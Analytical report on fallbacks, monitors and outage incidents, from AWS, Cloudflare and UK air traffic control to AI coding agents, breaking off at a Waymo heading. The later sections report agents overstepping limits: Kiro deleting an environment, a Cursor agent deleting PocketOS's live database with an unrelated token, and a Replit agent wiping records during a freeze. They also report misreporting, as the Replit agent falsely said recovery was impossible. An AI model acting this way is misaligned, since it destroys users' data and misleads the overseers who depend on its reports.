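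These rates are hypothetical, and an attacker can make them worse. Anyone who finds an input that reliably triggers this monitor can send that input every 30 seconds and keep the service in fallback all day (a forced fallback).

### What a backup is worth

Two channels that are each available 99% of the time look like a cheap route to high availability. If they fail independently, both are down for 1% of 1% of the time, and the pair is available 99.99% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's downtime has a shared cause, such as a common power supply or a bad update that reaches both. Each channel then has 0.1% of shared downtime and 0.9% of its own:

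downtime of the pair ≈ 0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.108%

The pair is now available about 99.89% of the time, and expected downtime is about 9.5 hours a year instead of 53 minutes. A third channel with the same weakness would cut that by only about 42 minutes, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the shared cause.

A second copy of the same program is close to the worst choice of fallback. In the UK air traffic failure of 2023, the main system and its backup stopped on the same flight plan. Different software should do better, but it is hard to say how much better. CSR, a software reliability research group at City, University of London, says that people in many applications regarded the benefits of diversity as "obvious", and that formal models came only more recently. According to Foo's summary of Sha's article, no method can ensure that separately written versions of a program have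 independent faults. Sha concludes that reliability depends less on how different the versions are than on having a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions.

The 99.99% figure also assumes that the switch to the backup never fails. If the switch fails one time in a hundred, two fully independent channels give only about 99.98%, because a failed switch then causes an outage about as often as a failed backup does.

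### Watchdog timers and saved states

A watchdog timer is one of the simplest monitors. It counts down, and the program it supervises must reset it before it reaches zero. If the program crashes or hangs, the resets stop, and the timer triggers a restart or a fallback. The timer needs no model of the program's decisions, so it works for AI agents as well as for older software. A 60-second timer can take a minute to detect a crash, but a 5-second timer will restart a healthy program that pauses for six seconds.

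If a background routine resets a watchdog timer every second, the resets will continue even while the main program achieves nothing, and the result is a gray failure. Engineers routinely use watchdogs to detect livelock, in which a program stays busy without making progress. An agent that keeps repeating a failing command is much like a program in livelock. A timer would catch this if it restarted only when the agent finished a task, rather than with every command. The timer also has to run separately from the program, or one crash could stop both.

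After a restart, the service needs a state to return to. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for agents, explains that in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state and existing authority to write it back, and no outsider can have already seen or acted on the change.

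Restoring a saved state exactly can erase work done since it was saved. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the other writer's change in all four trials. A procedure that merged the versions kept that change, and it left the file alone when both edits had touched the same line. Restoring a database also erased later work, because removing a table the agent had created removed a row added to it afterward. The tests used small artificial files and databases, so they show that a last-known-good state can be the wrong one to restore, but not how often.

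Restoring the agent itself has a different risk. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several recent works, mostly preprints, show that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions that have already taken effect elsewhere, unless the system has recorded those actions. For example, an agent might pay an invoice, crash, return to a state from before the payment and pay again. One system stores a compensating action for each remote change, such as a refund for a payment, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

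### Fallbacks that work without the failed component

A fallback should not depend on anything that may have failed along with the decision system. If a shop's card terminal needs permission from the bank's fraud service to skip the fraud check, it has no fallback when the connection drops. A rule stored on the terminal that lets it approve small payments would provide one.

Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, describes how an AI model in a future mobile network could stay active after it starts to perform badly. The network can send a command to return to an earlier model or to a method without AI, but an attacker or a fault may block that command. Protecting the command against forgery doesn't ensure that it arrives. Kumar therefore proposes that each node, such as a phone or base station, keep a non-AI fallback that it can start by itself when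 a timer runs out or it detects a failure. An attacker who blocks messages could then still force the node into fallback, but couldn't keep the bad model running.

In Kumar's simulation, corrective commands lost most of their benefit when they took effect late. The simulation used 150 trained controllers of varying quality, each taking over just as operating conditions changed. Leaving the new controller in charge gave an average service shortfall of 47.0, a measure of how far and how long performance fell short. Rolling back when performance crossed a threshold cut this to 20.5. Blending the trusted old controller with the new one, and reducing the new one's share at signs of instability, cut it to 7.6. When the corrective commands took effect five control steps late, the shortfall rose to 46.3 for rollback and 35.0 for blending. The steps don't correspond to any number of milliseconds.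 Kumar also didn't simulate local fallback, the remedy he proposes, so the results are evidence for fast correction rather than for local fallback in particular.

Local fallback is more complicated when two devices use a matched pair of models, one to compress measurements and the other to decode them. If only one device changes its model, the decoder may receive data it wasn't built to read. Kumar says such pairs need a defined recovery state for when the two models can't change together.

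### Graded responses

Full fallback is a drastic response to a single alarm. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes responding in stages. When a measurement crosses a hard limit, the system narrows the range of permitted actions. If the breaches persist, it reverts to a cautious policy. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise actions before the system commits to them. For example, an agent that manages servers might first lose permission to delete anything, then be limited to restarting one machine at a time, and finally need an engineer's approval for each restart.

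Grading can greatly reduce the disruption that false alarms cause. In the example with 1,010 alarms a day, suppose each alarm only holds up the suspicious decision while a second check examines it. If that check wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms and correctly confirms 99% of the real ones, the service goes into fallback about 20 times a day, for 10 minutes in total. The two checks together still catch 98% of the harmful decisions. But the two checks' errors have to be independent, so the second check can't be a copy of the first.

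Sending every alarm to a person would be impractical. Reviewing 1,010 alarms a day at two minutes each would take about 34 hours of work to find ten real problems. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under a rule that asks for approval before most changes that the agent can't exactly reverse. Of 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

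Dai and colleagues advise operators to set the thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, detection delay and the workload of human reviewers against each other. Their article is conceptual, and they don't test the scheme. They also don't say what should happen if nobody answers a request for approval. A request made at three in the morning may wait for hours, so the designer again has to choose in advance between letting the action go ahead without a reply (failing open) and holding it back (failing closed).

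## Incident reports on conventional automation

The systems in this section acted on fixed rules. One of them supplied data to a machine-learning model, but no AI chose the actions that interrupted service. The outages are still relevant to AI agents because these systems also observed, decided and acted in a loop, faster than people could follow. Their operators also depended on telemetry to learn that something had gone wrong. An AI agent in the same position would share these weaknesses, and its faults might take longer to trace, because engineers can read a rule and rerun it on the same input, while a language model may respond differently the second time.

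### Amazon, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer look up the address of DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the software that updates DynamoDB's DNS records.

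That software has two parts. A planner monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly issues a plan listing which addresses to use. Three programs called enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, then apply the plans to the directory. AWS runs three so that updates continue if one fails. Before an enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, the check and a clean-up routine combined badly:

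1. One enactor passed its check and then fell far behind, because it had to retry several updates. Meanwhile the planner issued many newer plans.
2. A second enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every entry and started the clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one just applied.
3. The delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
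4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and so removed every address from the entry.

Each rule makes sense by itself. A further rule against deleting the plan in use would have prevented the outage even at the last step. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the empty entry by hand.

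DynamoDB's directory entry went blank at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers had identified it as the source of the problem by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes later. By 1:15 AM, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools needed for the rest of the recovery. Engineers restored all the directory information at 2:25 AM, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their stored copies of the empty entry expired. The 157 minutes up to 2:25 AM equal about three years of the downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows.

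The disruption continued after the directory was repaired. AWS also rents out virtual machines, and a management program keeps a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical server that hosts them. The program renews each lease by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases ran out one after another during the outage. Virtual machines already running kept running, but the program would not start new ones on a server without a lease.

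When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it looks like a metastable failure sustained by retries. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting some of the program's machines, which emptied their queues. This second failure lasted three hours, longer than the fault that triggered it. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

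The backlog then moved to the program that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Its updates were running late by 6:21 AM and didn't return to normal until 10:36 AM. Engineers started to relax the limits on incoming work at 11:23 AM, and customers could start virtual machines normally again by 1:50 PM.

Late network settings also caused false failures in the health checks of AWS's load balancers, which spread requests over many machines. The health checker was testing new virtual machines before their settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed, and were repeatedly removed from the directory and put back. This switching overloaded the health checker and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Applications returned errors if their remaining capacity could not handle their load.

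The earlier example of ten machines had a similar loop, but those machines really had become too slow. Here much of the lost capacity was healthy, and the monitor was overloaded. AWS says the connection errors began at 5:30 AM and its monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, 82 minutes later. The first errors may have been too few to set off an alarm. At 9:36 AM engineers disabled automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the errors. AWS judged the service safer without this protection and left it off for four and a half hours, until 2:09 PM.

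AWS has since said it will adopt an action limit, capping how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. There was no such limit on 20 October, and engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes after detection to decide on the same kind of restraint and apply it by hand.

Two smaller failures that night show how hard it is to anticipate the conditions in which a fallback will run. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. Its designers had set it to bypass the system that supplies account data if a request to that system failed. The system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users for almost three hours. In Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, an automatic routine began replacing machines whose credentials had expired but could not start the replacements, which left the affected groups of machines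 unavailable. Staff finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the time AWS gives for the end of the event.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can write rules that block requests based on the score. The model reads a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

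Cloudflare (2025) published its account of the 18 November outage the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds the feature file to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare's proxies, the programs that handle each request, reserve memory for at most 200 features and normally use about 60. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit.

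Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two failed differently. The new proxy crashed and visitors got an error page, so in effect it failed closed. The old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as the mark of a bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore blocked people too, while websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. With the old proxy, the outcome depended on rules that customers had written for a different purpose and that could not distinguish a missing score from a bad one.

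Both proxies could probably have kept working if they had rejected the oversized file and continued with the previous one. Engineers eventually restored that last-known-good file by hand. Cloudflare now plans to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline, although the text of the same report gives the start as 11:20. An engineer began investigating at 11:32, and the incident call opened at 11:35. The team was not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37.

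Engineers spent much of that time on a wrong lead. They first saw poor performance in a storage service called Workers KV and tried to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. They also suspected an attack, partly because the whole network could recover or fail again every five minutes, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the permission change was reaching the database gradually, so a query could produce a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, then went down by coincidence, and some engineers took this as a sign that somebody was attacking both. Cloudflare had also seen a series of very large attacks shortly before.

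Cloudflare doesn't say how long the suspicion delayed the diagnosis. The mistake is understandable because a flood of hostile traffic and a bad file can produce the same error page. Once the bad file had reached every part of the network, the failure was no longer intermittent, so that misleading clue disappeared.

The debugging tools also made responses noticeably slower. They automatically attach extra information to every unexpected error, which takes little processing capacity when errors are rare but took a lot when errors affected a large share of traffic. Cloudflare says it will stop error reports from overwhelming its systems. One way is to limit what the monitor does, for instance by having it attach detailed information to only the first hundred copies of the same error.

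Service recovered in stages. At 13:05, before finding the cause, engineers switched Workers KV and a login service from the new proxy to an older version, which had the same problem but with milder effects. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new feature files and finished testing an old one, which they sent to the whole network at 14:30. Most traffic then recovered. Retries and a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

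Most customers who weren't already logged in to the dashboard could not get in, because its login page used Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots, and that test was down. Someone whose website was turning away every visitor would have struggled to switch off the rule responsible. Cloudflare also plans more kill switches that can turn off a feature across the network. A switch for the bot detector could have saved part of the 53 minutes between diagnosis and repair, and more if engineers had used it earlier to test whether the detector was to blame.

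### UK air traffic control, August 2023

On the morning of 28 August 2023, one airline's plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace, although the plan complied with the international rules. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a four-person panel from outside the operator, describes the failure in detail.

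A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds more waypoints and passes the plan on. Software at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, then works out where the flight enters and leaves UK airspace. It accepts an exit point only if the airline's original plan included it. In this case, it rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added, then checked a third, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

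The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup system took over, read the same plan and disconnected too, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived at 8:32.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that its main purpose was to cover hardware faults and broken connections. It could not protect against a common-cause software failure. When asked by the panel, the supplier agreed that, with hindsight, the designers should not have let the backup receive a flight plan that had already stopped the first system.

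NATS defended the shutdown. The software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many, so the company considered it safest to stop and alert an engineer. The supplier added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages amend earlier ones. Controllers continued to work safely, and nobody reported a safety incident resulting directly from the failure. The panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the faulty plan and continued with the rest.

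Tests in June 2024 support the panel. NATS found that the 2018 version of the software would have passed this plan to a person and continued processing the others. The supplier had substantially rewritten the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the relevant check. NATS had not known that the old version contained it. By August 2023 the system had handled more than 15 million plans without receiving one with this combination of waypoints, so nothing in its record showed that the check was missing.

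The shutdown raised an alarm, so the failure was detected almost immediately, but the diagnosis took more than four hours. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue because the software had not confirmed processing it. Restarting, the usual first remedy, could not work because each time engineers reconnected the system, the queue sent the plan again and the system shut down again.

Help also arrived slowly. The engineer on duty tried a restart at 8:59 and contacted a system specialist at 9:06. It was a public holiday, so the specialist was on call at home and first tried to fix the fault remotely. A full restart required someone on site, and the specialist didn't get there until 11:47. NATS contacted its own design expert at 11:53 and held a call with the supplier at 12:39. By 12:58 the supplier's engineers were directing the steps to isolate the faulty plan. Test plans went through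 at 13:26, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27. No single manager was in charge of the incident. The panel noted that staff had followed the escalation procedure, which brought in the people with the most relevant knowledge last.

In the meantime, NATS fell back on entering flight plans by hand. Its main centre had seven terminals for this, normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejects. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. They concentrated on updating the data for flights already in the air, because controllers need it to be accurate.

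Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, which gave NATS some time before it had to cut traffic. But stored data become less accurate as flights change speed or route. NATS estimates that staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours, so storing more data would not help much. From 11:00, NATS limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour. The limit fell to 60 around 12:30, as the stored data ran out, and to 30 at 13:00. The last restriction ended at 18:03, over three and a half hours after the software recovered.

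The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could provide 80% of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months. Even if they prevented the entire cost of such a failure, they would pay for themselves only if one happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing errors, which could endanger flights. The panel accepted that such a large manual fallback wasn't justified, but asked NATS to look for an option between that and its existing fallback.

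### The silent alarm of 2003

An alarm system that failed without its operators noticing contributed to the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which hit an area with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled shortly after 14:14. The main server running it failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over the program, still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff received automatic alerts about both server failures and restarted the main server at 15:08. They believed they had fixed it, but didn't check with the control room that the alarms worked. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The operators heard no alarms, assumed that the grid was healthy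 and discounted phone calls suggesting otherwise. One of them first told the computer staff about the alarms at 15:42, and the blackout began a few minutes after 16:00. The rest of the monitoring system was still collecting valid readings for most of that time, so operators who knew about the fault could have checked the grid screen by screen. A test alarm every minute would have revealed the failure almost at once.

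### Detection, diagnosis and fallback compared

The table gives a rough comparison of the incidents, with times measured from the start of each fault. The AWS load balancers have their own row because their problems began after engineers had repaired DynamoDB.

| Fault | Detected after | Cause identified after | Main repair after | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, 2025 | Not published | 50 min | 2 h 37 min | Copies of some customers' data in other regions, which stayed usable |
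| AWS load balancers, 2025 | 1 h 22 min | Not published | 4 h 6 min | Automatic failover, which removed healthy capacity |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min | Older proxy with milder symptoms |
| UK flight plans, 2023 | Under 1 min | About 4 h 26 min | 5 h 55 min | Identical backup, which failed; then manual entry at about 8% of capacity |
| FirstEnergy alarms, 2003 | About 1 h 28 min | After the blackout | After the blackout | Backup server, which failed after 13 min |

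Faster detection would have made little difference at Cloudflare or NATS, where diagnosis took up about 70% of the time before the main repair. Treynor and colleagues allowed ten minutes to diagnose and mitigate a fault. None of the reports includes a diagnosis that quick, even though these companies had specialists available and all except NATS, whose failure fell on a holiday, had large teams working on the problem. But at FirstEnergy and in AWS's load balancers, the delay in noticing the problem was long enough on its own to do serious harm.

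Diagnosis was slow partly because the triggers were ordinary events, such as a delayed update, a change of permissions and a valid flight plan. In the 2023 and 2025 cases, the software followed its rules, so engineers were looking for a bad combination of working parts. A routine change may also have caused the five-hour halt to flights across the US in November 2026. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who blamed a network update.

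The fallbacks did better the less they shared with what had failed. NATS's identical backup failed within seconds. When FirstEnergy's backup server took over, the stalled program was transferred to it too. Cloudflare's older proxy read the same bad file as the new one, but its different code produced wrong scores instead of crashing, which hurt fewer customers. DynamoDB customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. These cases are too few to show how much diversity helps on average, but they are consistent with the theory that it does help.

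The AWS outage also fits Hochstein's conjecture about reliability features. AWS ran three enactors for reliability. With only one, there would have been no second enactor to delete the plan that the delayed one had just applied, so the redundancy was probably a necessary part of the cause. Automatic failover then made the load-balancer errors worse. AWS still has a reason to run more than one enactor, because any fault in a single enactor would stop updates to the directory.

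### What operators' own reports can establish

An operator's report is usually the only source for what happened inside a system, because nobody else has the logs. It is strong evidence for the order of events and how the failure happened, especially where the details embarrass the company. AWS reported that it lacked a recovery procedure, and Cloudflare reported that it had searched for an attacker; neither company had much reason to invent these details.

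Outsiders can check some of the outage's symptoms, but they can't see a duplicated row in a database. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, requested a page through Cloudflare during the outage and got an error. The response lacked the components that the proxy loads after it successfully reads the bot detector's configuration, which is consistent with Cloudflare's account.

Operators also decide what to leave out of their reports. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely credits AWS with publishing its report three days after the incident, compared with four months after a similarly large one in 2023. But he lists questions that the report leaves open, including why the first enactor slowed down so much and whether an enactor had ever fallen far behind before. The second question matters most for judging risk, because earlier near misses would suggest that the outage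 was more likely than it appears. Retellings can also add details that the operator's report doesn't contain. Gergely writes that the planner had started to produce plans much faster than before, whereas AWS says only that it continued to run and produced many newer plans.

Cloudflare writes that the feature file doubled in size and that the bot detector normally uses about 60 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, yet the file exceeded the limit of 200. Either the duplicates multiplied the rows more than Cloudflare's summary suggests, or the file held more rows than the detector used. Neither AWS nor Cloudflare states what share of requests failed, so readers can work out how long the outages lasted but not how much availability users lost by the measure Google recommends.

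Incident reports list planned repairs, but readers seldom learn whether the repairs worked. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, according to ThousandEyes, 17 days after it published its list of planned repairs. The new outage doesn't by itself show that the repairs were inadequate, since they may have been unfinished or unrelated to the new fault.

Independent investigators can go further. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel questioned NATS, its supplier, and the airlines and airports that bore much of the disruption. It learned that NATS held its first call with airlines more than three hours after the failure, and that one group of airports found out from BBC News. NATS had found that it was "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of its systems and classed this finding as minor, but the panel called it major. Such reviews are slow, however, and depend on the operator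 for technical facts. The panel finished its report in May 2024, but NATS did not tell it about the check missing from the 2021 software until July. The Civil Aviation Authority lists the final report under November 2024, almost 15 months after the failure.

Investigators also differ in how far back they trace causes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability body NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by the people and organisations involved, such as those responsible for keeping trees clear of power lines. By that standard, AWS's account of the two enactors explains how the directory entry became empty, but not why nobody had found the flaw during design reviews or tests.

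## Incident reports on AI agents and driverless cars

People find it harder to agree on how far back to trace a cause when an AI agent took the action. One engineer may have given the agent its task, another may have set its permissions, and the vendor may have promised that the agent asks before doing anything destructive. Each can point out, often correctly, that the outage also required someone else's mistake. There is also less evidence, because most of these incidents became public through newspapers or customers' posts rather than through timelines like those AWS and Cloudflare published in 2025.

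### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment the service ran in, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Under a 99.9% availability target, 13 hours is nearly 18 months' worth of allowed downtime.

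In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon said that a role, meaning the set of permissions attached to an account, was misconfigured and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, while the Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

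Both descriptions can be accurate, but they suggest different fixes. If the problem was one faulty role, correcting it removes the danger. But if agents inherit all their users' permissions, even a correct role can be dangerous, because some engineers need to be able to delete a live environment and their agents could then delete it too. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That change fits the newspaper's account of a missing second approval slightly better than the explanation of a single faulty role, although a company might well add a second check after a purely human error.

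Amazon's reply doesn't address the central claim, that Kiro decided to delete the environment. It also omits Kiro's task, how long the problem took to detect, how long the interruption lasted and how Amazon restored service. Amazon stresses that the event was small, with one service affected and no customer inquiries. The lack of inquiries is weak evidence about the harm, because customers may have just tried the page again the next day, and a count of complaints doesn't show what share of requests failed.

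The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that this incident affected AWS. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

Three months later, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, by the Financial Times's count. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported damage at about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A second outage on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. For almost six hours, shoppers could not buy anything, see prices or view account details. The official cause was a faulty software update, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*.

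The dispute is over how much AI contributed to the incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document prepared for a meeting about them. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, acknowledged in a note to staff that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

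Amazon responds that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so it is unclear whether AI contributed to the six-hour outage.

These accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. A change can be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code, as when an engineer asks a tool for advice and then writes the change by hand. Amazon's statement also covers a few outages within one week, so it doesn't address the early document's broader claim of a pattern over several months. It is unclear whether the phrase was deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

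According to Amazon, the AI tool changed nothing itself. A person acted on its advice, and the outage still happened. This weakens the idea that human approval is enough. If the person relies on the agent for the facts, they will repeat its errors, much as two copies of one program fail on the same input. An independent check would have to use other information, such as the date of the wiki page or a trial of the change on a small part of the site. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have, which suggests that a limit on actions was missing or too loose.

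Reports of what Amazon did next also conflict. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers, during which engineers must get two reviews and document each change. The Safety Mag reports that the reset also includes automated reliability checks. heise online reports a rule that experienced staff must review AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. That denial conflicts with the rule heise online describes, but it would be compatible with a reset that covers every change to a critical system, whether or not AI helped write it.

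Treadwell called the new steps "controlled friction". Friction can itself reduce availability, because a rule that delays a harmful change by an hour can also delay an urgent repair by an hour unless the operator exempts emergencies.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

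The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway's systems accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The agent sent one command, and Railway's API deleted the database within nine seconds, without requiring confirmation.

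Crane noticed the loss quickly and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. But Crane writes that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to be gone too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

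*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of chaos, but Crane's own figure is the time between the deletion and his post, not the length of the outage. By the time he posted, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with three months of records missing, though he doesn't say when it came back. A measure that treats a service as either up or down would count it as restored once it was running on the backup, even for a rental firm that couldn't find Saturday's bookings. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

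Cooper and Crane both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. So most of the two days probably went into finding out that a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. NATS had a similar delay in 2023, when the staff who knew most about its flight-plan software were the last to join the work.

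#### Why no alarm could have helped

A single action did the damage, as in the earlier payroll server example, so neither an alarm nor an action limit could have prevented it. The command also looked normal. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API carried out the request as it would have done for an automated deployment script. A monitor at Railway would have needed a way to tell that this valid command was a mistake, and would have had to hold it back while checking.

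Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. If that delay had existed in April, Crane could have noticed the deletion after ten minutes and still had almost 48 hours to cancel it. In Schwartau's terms, the delay raises protection time from almost nothing to far more than detection and response take.

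A delay also makes alarms useful again, and sometimes essential. If a database works normally until its deletion takes effect, nobody will notice anything wrong, and the 48 hours can run out unless an alarm warns somebody.

#### What the companies dispute

Crane and Railway agree that the agent chose to delete the volume and that nobody had told it to. They disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power and could not be limited. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed.

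They also differ on the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the command only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The data was recovered, so Railway is right that a usable copy survived. For two days, though, that copy did not help the customer, because a fallback cannot restore service if nobody knows about it.

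Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions. The phrase attributes the agent to the customer, but he also says the API command lacked Railway's delayed-delete protection, which was Railway's omission. Crane isn't neutral either, since his business had suffered and he had contacted lawyers. He also blames Cursor, which advertises safeguards against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

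### Replit, July 2025, and what agents say afterwards

Written rules forbade the PocketOS agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, which sells a platform for building software, had broken a similar instruction. Jason Lemkin was testing the platform and, according to Fortune (2025), had declared a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change to live systems. The agent still wiped live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

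In both cases the safeguard was a written instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Revoking the agent's write access to the database during the freeze would have prevented the deletion even if the agent ignored every instruction.

When their users questioned them, the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. These confessions are poor evidence of why the agents acted, because a language model asked to explain a deletion will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command.

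The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. As Vanlightly recounts, Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, the data would have been lost permanently. Operators therefore need a source of recovery advice other than the agent that caused the damage, and logs of the commands it sent are better evidence than its own account.

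### Waymo, December 2025

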